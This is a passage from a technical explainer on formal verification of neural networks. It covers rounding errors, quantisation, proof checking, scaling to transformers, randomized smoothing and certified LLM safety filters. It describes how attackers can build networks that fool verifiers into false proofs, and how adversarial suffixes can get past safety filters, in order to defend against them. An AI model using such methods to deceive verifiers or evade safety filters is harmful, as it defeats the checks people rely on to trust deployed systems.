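(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

for an input x between 0.9 and 1. With real numbers, the large terms cancel and the margin is at least 0.4. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum in brackets always rounds to 16,777,216, so the margin is −0.5 and the network is wrong for every input in the region.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, so rounding usually matters only when the margin is close to zero. But Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness results for an existing network. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results, which is a risk for a client who buys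 a network from an untrusted supplier.

The verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. If the true lower bound on the margin is −0.0000001 and the verifier rounds it up to a positive number, it reports a false proof. A floating-point-sound verifier prevents this, for example by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it is floating-point sound on an ordinary processor, but they don't say this about its faster mode on a graphics card. A client should therefore ask which mode produced the certificate.

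Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may prove a property only of the network computed in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this is the wrong target, because users run the rounded version. A simple precaution is to accept a proof only if the lower bound on the margin is well above zero, say 0.001. This protects against ordinary rounding errors, but not against a network built to deceive, like the one above, which had a proven margin of 0.4.

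### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier years, so they scored the results twice. With zero tolerance, a counterexample had to violate the property on the organisers' machine. The second scoring also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating it by up to 1e-6. The table shows how many incorrect results or missing counterexamples each tool had under the two rules.

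| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule.

SobolBox is unsound by design, as its developer openly says. It samples inputs, searches near those that produced the most extreme outputs for even more extreme ones, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation of the property. This result is closer to a failed attack than to a proof, and a client should not accept it as a certificate.

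The additional errors of CORA and NeuralSAT all come from SoundnessBench, where each of the 50 queries had a counterexample that year. With zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN received points for refuting all 50, while NeuralSAT received points for "proving" 12 of them and CORA for "proving" 18. NNV's 19 errors all come from the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which it had won with 190 proofs under zero tolerance. These errors may be explained by a statistical method that NNV can use for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

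Neither column gives the true number of false proofs. With zero tolerance, a rounding error on the organisers' machine can disqualify a real counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed. With a tolerance, an input that the network classifies correctly can count as a counterexample. For example, if the smallest margin is 0.0000005, a proof of robustness is correct but could be counted as false.

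In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's output for a counterexample fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They also fixed the software versions for the check. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still turn out differently elsewhere. A client can reduce this uncertainty by running every counterexample on the device the product will use.

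### When the product runs a different network

Quantisation compresses a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Quantisation can destroy or create robustness. Suppose the margin is a weighted difference between two inputs, each between 0.95 and 1.05, and quantisation rounds the weights to one decimal place.

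| Original margin | Smallest value | Quantised margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 0.03 | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.05 |
| 0.56x₁ − 0.54x₂ | −0.035 | 0.6x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.045 |

The first network is robust only before quantisation and the second only after it, so a team should verify the quantised network if its tool supports that. Otherwise, the team can try to prove that the original network's margin always exceeds the largest change quantisation could cause.

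Preprocessing can cause a similar mismatch. Before an image reaches the network, other software may crop it, resize it and rescale its colours. If the product's software resizes images differently from the software used in training, pixels along sharp edges may change by more than ε. If it swaps the red and blue channels, the network receives inputs that no certificate covers.

Rescaling can also make the verified region too small. Many networks expect colour values that have been divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a team that enters 8/255 for ε will verify changes of up to two brightness steps instead of eight. Adding the rescaling to the network, as CAISAR does, avoids this mistake.

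The team usually also has to convert the network, first to ONNX for the verifier and then to another format for the device. A converter may merge layers, which changes the rounding, or misread a setting such as the step size of a pooling window. Differences between programs occurred in the 2025 competition, where the outputs that some tools reported for their counterexamples did not match those of the standard ONNX software, so the organisers ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them.

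After each conversion, the team can run both versions on the same few thousand inputs and compare the scores. These inputs should include the counterexamples and the inputs with the smallest margins, where a small difference is most likely to change the answer. This test cannot prove that the two versions always agree, but it should reveal most of the serious conversion errors.

### Checking a proof with a second program

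A second verifier can catch a bug in the first if the two programs are independent enough. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs about average pooling. PyRAT did not make this mistake, but it proved fewer of SoundnessBench's ordinary queries, so it will often return "unknown". The second verifier should also use a different external solver, since the Marabou bug may lie in Marabou's connection to Gurobi.

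Developers can also test a verifier's bounds directly. ACT does this by running the network on sample inputs from the region and checking whether the results lie within the computed bounds. A single value clearly outside them reveals an error. This test would probably have exposed the average-pooling bug without any hidden counterexamples.

The most thorough way to check a "proved" verdict is to have the verifier produce a proof that a small, separate program can confirm. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that verifiers are too complex to prove correct, but that a checker may be simple enough. The verifier Marabou can record its search as a tree with one branch for each case of a split. At the end of each branch, it stores a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

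The two-neuron network with the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ shows how this works. When both neurons are active, the constraints are:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- x₁ ≤ 1
- h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5, which any counterexample must satisfy

Adding the first two constraints gives h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. Twice the third gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, which contradicts the fourth. The multipliers are 1, 1, 2 and 1. The checker only has to do this arithmetic, without repeating the search that found the multipliers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how a checker does this for every branch and accepts the proof only if all branches pass.

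In the experiments in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), recording proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than solving. The checker rejected 77 branches, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou.

One weakness of the standard checker is that it also uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a version that calculates exactly and is written in Imandra, a system that can also prove programs correct. Its developers proved the new checker's core sound. In their test, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve the queries and produce the proofs, and its standard checker took about 0.05 seconds on average.

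These proofs do not yet cover everything a service would need. Marabou simplifies a query before it starts recording the proof, so the proof leaves out that step. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the proof mode also works with only some of the tool's features. If the verifier parses a layer incorrectly and passes the wrong equations to the checker, the checker will confirm a proof about the wrong network.

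Proof size is another obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof grows with the number of splits. The search for the drone controller in the Clip-and-Verify experiments had 1.1 billion subproblems. If about half of these were final branches and each needed 1,000 four-byte numbers, the proof would be about two terabytes. The 2025 paper's method is meant to keep proofs smaller by first simplifying the network. One proof then covers the simplified network, and another shows that the result carries over to the original.

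NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually, but in 2026 a tool could still receive full points for a "proved" verdict without supplying a proof. A client who needs a checkable proof may therefore have to accept a slower tool or a smaller network.

### What to ask the provider to record

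A client can ask for the following information with the report:

- A hash of the network file and of each specification file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different code.
- The arithmetic of the verifier and of the product, including the number of bits, the type of processor and whether the verifier accounts for rounding.
- The exact version of the verifier and of the libraries and solvers it uses, with all settings.
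- The hardware and the time limit for each query.
- The result of every query, including unknown results, timeouts and crashes, with the lower bound on the margin for each proof.
- Every counterexample as a file, with the scores it produced and the software that computed them.
- The preprocessing and conversion steps between the verified network and the product, with the results of any comparison between the two.

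A script should create this record automatically. The competition reports for 2025 and 2026 give the same version code for NeuralSAT, but its incorrect results rose from 5 to 94. Readers cannot tell from the version code alone whether the developers forgot to update it or whether the stricter rules for counterexamples and the changed benchmarks explain the increase.

The client can also test the provider by including a few networks with planted counterexamples among the real queries. If the provider reports a proof for one of them, the client should not accept its other proofs until the cause is known.

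## How far verification reaches as models grow

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2025 verification competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGG16, but only 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Kaulen and colleagues report both results, and the 2026 competition produced almost the same ones.

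### Why a large network can be easy to verify

VGG16's input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. The benchmark's perturbation regions allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. If only one pixel may change, most of the network hardly matters for the proof. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a window of 3 × 3 pixels, and the layer has 64 neurons for each pixel position, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The verifier gets the values of all the others from a single run of the network. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but a small change usually leaves few neurons undecided.

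Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 queries, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. These results don't establish that a verifier could handle VGG16 if every input value may change by 2/255, because there were only 18 queries and some cover very few pixels.

The table shows how many queries two of the tools settled in 2026 on networks of very different sizes.

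| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Image generator with distance check | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
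| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The image generator draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Only five numbers vary, so a verifier can split their ranges into small pieces. The lattice networks have two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

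The drone controller is the smallest network in the table, yet PyRAT settled only 8 of its 80 queries, all by finding counterexamples. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN settled any of them. The stability property must hold across whole ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states, where loose bounds quickly fail.

The type of layer also affects how far verification reaches. In the traffic-sign networks, a neuron whose input range includes zero may output either −1 or +1, however narrow that range is, whereas a ReLU with a narrow input range also has a narrow output range.

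How a network is trained can affect verification more than its size or ε. In Ladner and colleagues' test of six networks with certified training, one CIFAR-10 network had 6.6% timeouts at ε = 2/255, and a wider version had 14.3%. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.3% of the images for either width, although the region was much larger. Training for the larger ε probably left fewer neurons that switch between active and inactive. Even SuperSimple, which never splits a query, settled 149 of 150 queries about malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters.

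A team that wants to know whether verification is feasible for its network should therefore count the inputs that vary and measure how many neurons are undecided at the intended ε. Both checks take a few minutes and are a better guide to feasibility than the size of the model file.

### Running out of memory

A verifier needs much more memory than an ordinary run of the network. Besides the weights, linear relaxation stores coefficients that link the neurons of one layer to those of another. For VGG16's first two layers, with 3.2 million neurons each, a full table of coefficients would have about 10^13 entries and take up 41 terabytes. Verifiers avoid storing most of this table because each neuron depends on only a small window of the layer before it and because they can skip neurons whose ranges don't cross zero.

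*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes methods for splitting the remaining load between two graphics cards. The first method gives each card half the weights and half the coefficients. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, this reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per card. But on deeper networks, the method has to use interval bound propagation for some hidden neurons. The bounds for a network with six layers of 256 neurons shifted by as much as 792, so they were still sound but useless in practice.

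Their second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before the verifier uses it. The bounds were identical to those from a single card, but peak memory fell by only 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes, which this method doesn't divide, took up more memory than the weights. More hardware will help with larger networks, but not in proportion to its cost.

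### What makes transformers hard

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Its attention layers then mix information between tokens. From each token i, linear layers compute three lists, qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ, each of length d. Attention combines them in three steps:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

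outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i. Softmax, the second step, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average.

Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, first in qᵢ · kⱼ and again in wᵢⱼvⱼ, whereas a layer in a ReLU network multiplies them by fixed weights. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0, both bounds give −1, although the product is 0. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so it quadruples when both ranges double. Each attention score sums d such products, and their errors can add up too.

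Softmax causes a different problem because its weights always add up to 1, and a verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this. Suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10, but the verifier returns a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. If the verifier can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, a value of 1 can become anything from 1 to 10.

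Splitting is also less effective than in ReLU networks. Products and exponentials stay curved however often the verifier splits them, so each split reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and the search may never end.

The α,β-CROWN team made its two vision transformers easier to verify by giving them only two and three layers, with three attention heads each. The team also used batch normalisation, which is linear after training because its numbers are then fixed. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255 and with 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries in 2026, compared with 125 a year earlier. PyRAT's count fell from 83 to 70 and NeuralSAT's from 67 to 63. ACT's 200 reported proofs remain unchecked. These results don't measure certified accuracy, because the team had removed images with known counterexamples and those that simple bounds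 could prove.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) is one example of new work aimed at tighter bounds, but the competition results so far show no sign of rapid progress.

Verification can handle much larger transformers when few inputs vary. According to a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Safe Intelligence has reported validating image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, including vision transformers, against rotation, scaling and translation. The company's method, H²V, reduces several such changes to a single path and searches along it, using a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

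For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 at a rotation of 0° and 0.4 at 1°, and it can change by at most 0.6 per degree. Between the two angles it can't fall below (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.15, so the network is robust for every angle in between. This takes only two runs of the network, whatever its size. The difficulty is establishing the limit of 0.6. If it was estimated from samples and the true limit is 1.2, the margin could fall to −0.15 and the proof is wrong. According to the profile, H²V is sound only under specified conditions, so a client should ask how the company establishes them for the client's network.

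### Language models and the missing distance

With text, even the perturbation region is hard to define. Suppose a question has 20 words and each position has 10 acceptable options. This gives 10^20 possible texts, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years. A verifier can avoid checking every text by representing each word as an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses for it, and drawing a box around the embeddings of the 10 options. But the embeddings may be far apart, so the box is large, the resulting bounds are loose, and most points in the box correspond to no word.

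Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how far apart two texts are in meaning. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. Image verification can rely on a photograph of a stop sign still showing a stop sign after every pixel has changed by two brightness steps, but even a limit of one changed word does not guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning.

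The required output is just as unclear. A classifier has one correct class for each input, whereas a language model can answer a medical question well in many ways. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof about the first token covers only one step of a 200-token answer.

The safeNLP benchmark, which supplies the sentence classifiers in the table, avoids these problems by verifying a much smaller network. One of its two data sets contains questions from people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other contains medical questions. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then classifies the sentence as belonging to the class of interest or not. A chatbot could use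 such a classifier to determine when to disclose that it is a machine.

To build a perturbation region, the developers changed characters and words in a sentence and had another language model rephrase it. They computed the embeddings of all these variants and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries within 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662. The classifiers failed 61% of the queries even though the developers had trained them adversarially on these same boxes. However, each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. The proofs cover every variant the developers generated, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Nobody verified Sentence-BERT, the model that computes the embeddings.

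### What certificates for language models guarantee

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verification method to whole language models, up to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 transformer layers. The method checks whether the model's choice of next token for a given text stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. It encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope built from the model's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Computing the full table for all 50,257 possible tokens would take too long, so the method works without it. It also widens its estimates by a safety factor.

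With a factor of 1.5, some of its verdicts were wrong. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks contradicted none of the verdicts in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, BERT-tiny, but the share of cases certified at ε = 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. Because the factor comes from experiments, a certificate is not a proof. A region this small probably contains no other word's embedding, so the result concerns numerical disturbances inside the model rather than changes to the text.

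*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for text by restricting the attacker, who may only append up to, say, 20 tokens to a harmful request to confuse a safety filter. The defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 versions with the last one, two, and up to 20 tokens removed. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the request. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter flags the original, no allowed suffix can prevent the rejection.

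This argument works for a filter of any size and doesn't require access to its weights. However, it doesn't cover rewording, and every additional check is another chance to reject a harmless request. It also requires more computation if the attacker has more freedom. If up to three added tokens may appear anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, the system must run 166,751 checks.

Other certificates concern averages over many prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly generate prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention. They check the answers for bias and compute a range that, with high confidence, contains the true probability of an unbiased response. This works on models available only through an API. The certificate doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer to any particular prompt, and it depends on the program that judges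 the answers.

### Randomized smoothing

For large image classifiers, the main alternative to analysing the layers is randomized smoothing. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

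Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much the image can change without affecting the vote. If f returns the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 size is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

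Among classifiers that give the winning class probability p, the one whose vote is easiest to overturn divides the input space with a flat boundary. Moving the image a distance r straight toward that boundary reduces the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For every other classifier with the same p, an attacker has to move the image at least as far. The proof doesn't depend on the size or design of f, so the method works without access to the weights.

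With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16, for colour values between 0 and 1. R limits the combined change to the whole image. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph change equally, each may change by only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness step. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of 17.3, about 15 times the guaranteed radius.

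Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from the votes. Each certificate is therefore statistical, and even if the code is perfect, it can be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% at the usual setting. The number of votes also limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the program can certify a radius of at most about 1.2 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit is about 1.9.

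Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. At that speed, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days. They certified 49% of their test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) improved these figures by removing most of the noise before classification. It used an existing image generator to remove the noise and an existing classifier to label the result. Together the two networks have more than 800 million parameters. They certified 71% at a radius of 0.5 and 38% at a radius of 1.5. The larger radius is just short of the 1.52 needed to cover a change of 1/255 to every value. No verifier that bounds a network layer by layer has come close to these results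 on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so the product has to take the vote each time it classifies an image. This may require 100 or 1,000 noisy copies, which multiplies the computation accordingly. That may be acceptable for medical scans processed overnight, but hardly for a weeding robot that has to classify each plant as it drives past. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate, and a larger σ allows a larger certified radius but causes more mistakes.

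### Guarantees from samples

Statistical methods take less compute than formal verification but give a weaker guarantee. A tester can draw 3,000 random perturbations from a region and run the network on each. If the network makes no mistakes, its failure rate on such perturbations is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need access to the weights, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the network's size.

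Conformal prediction, which NNV offers for large networks, supports a similar statement about a new sample. If someone draws 1,000 random perturbations in the same way, the chance that the last one has a lower margin than all of the first 999 is at most 1 in 1,000.

Both statements assume that the perturbation is random, but an attacker chooses it deliberately. Suppose a network fails only if 100 particular values all increase. Random changes would produce this pattern with probability 2^−100, so no realistic number of samples would reveal it, while a gradient attack could find it in one step. Sampling is a reasonable check for sensor noise, but a report should never list its results in the same column as proofs.

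### What services can offer for large models

A client with a large model can have a small part of the system verified. For instance, if a language model suggests a driving speed for a robot, a small network or ordinary program can check each suggestion before it reaches the motor. A verifier can then prove that the checker never lets through a speed above the limit, whatever the language model suggests. Similarly, safeNLP's developers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems.

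Such a proof is valuable when the component's output is final and the dangerous outcome is easy to define. It helps less if the component depends on an unverified one. For example, a filter that works on embeddings can fail because the embedding model maps a harmful question close to harmless ones, and a proof about the filter won't reveal this.

A large network can also be verified in parts. The verifier proves bounds on each of the first half's outputs, then proves the required property for every input to the second half within those bounds. NeuralSAT's developers have worked on this approach. It saves memory, but the bounds don't capture how the first half's outputs depend on one another, so the second proof is harder than it needs to be.

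For models that are too large to verify, a service can offer smoothing or sampling, with the limits described above, or tests based on a written specification. Safe Intelligence introduced Spec27, a product for specification-based testing, in early access in 2026. According to AI Engineer's profile, a team defines the behaviour it expects from an AI application or agent, and Spec27 generates robustness and security tests from that definition. Spec27 also monitors the system in use. It works through the same access points as ordinary users and doesn't need the weights or the code.

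Spec27 can test a chatbot built on another company's model, which no verifier could analyse from outside. But it is a testing tool, so a run without violations proves nothing about untested prompts. Its developer's verification platform covers neural networks and decision trees for image and tabular data. The company was founded on formal verification but chose testing for AI applications and agents, which suggests that proofs are not currently practical for them.

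### Faster verifiers or better specifications?

Some researchers expect verification to keep scaling, and they have evidence. α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 queries on the two CIFAR-100 classifiers in 2025 and 160 in 2026, with the same type of machine and the same time limit. One of these classifiers is almost a standard ResNet-18. Several graphics cards can share the work, and new verifiers take less time to build, as Vibecheck's second place showed. Networks can also be designed for verification, for example with batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation.

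Verification is still far from reaching the largest language models. The largest open ones have a trillion parameters or more, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Even for GPT-2, current methods certify less than half of the cases, in a tiny region and without a full proof. Verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, so faster hardware alone is unlikely to close the gap.

Critics consider the missing specifications a deeper obstacle. Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a mathematical definition of "harmful medical advice" before it could prove that a chatbot never gives any. The new version of VNN-LIB can express more complicated properties, and Ladner and colleagues hope it will encourage harder benchmarks, but people still have to work out what to specify.

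Which obstacle matters more depends on the model. A team can already specify a useful input region for an image classifier, so faster verifiers and better training would help immediately. For a general-purpose chatbot, the specification is the harder part, and a team would gain more from narrowing the task first. For example, requiring a model to flag every question on a given list, even with 20 extra tokens at the end, is modest but precise enough to prove.
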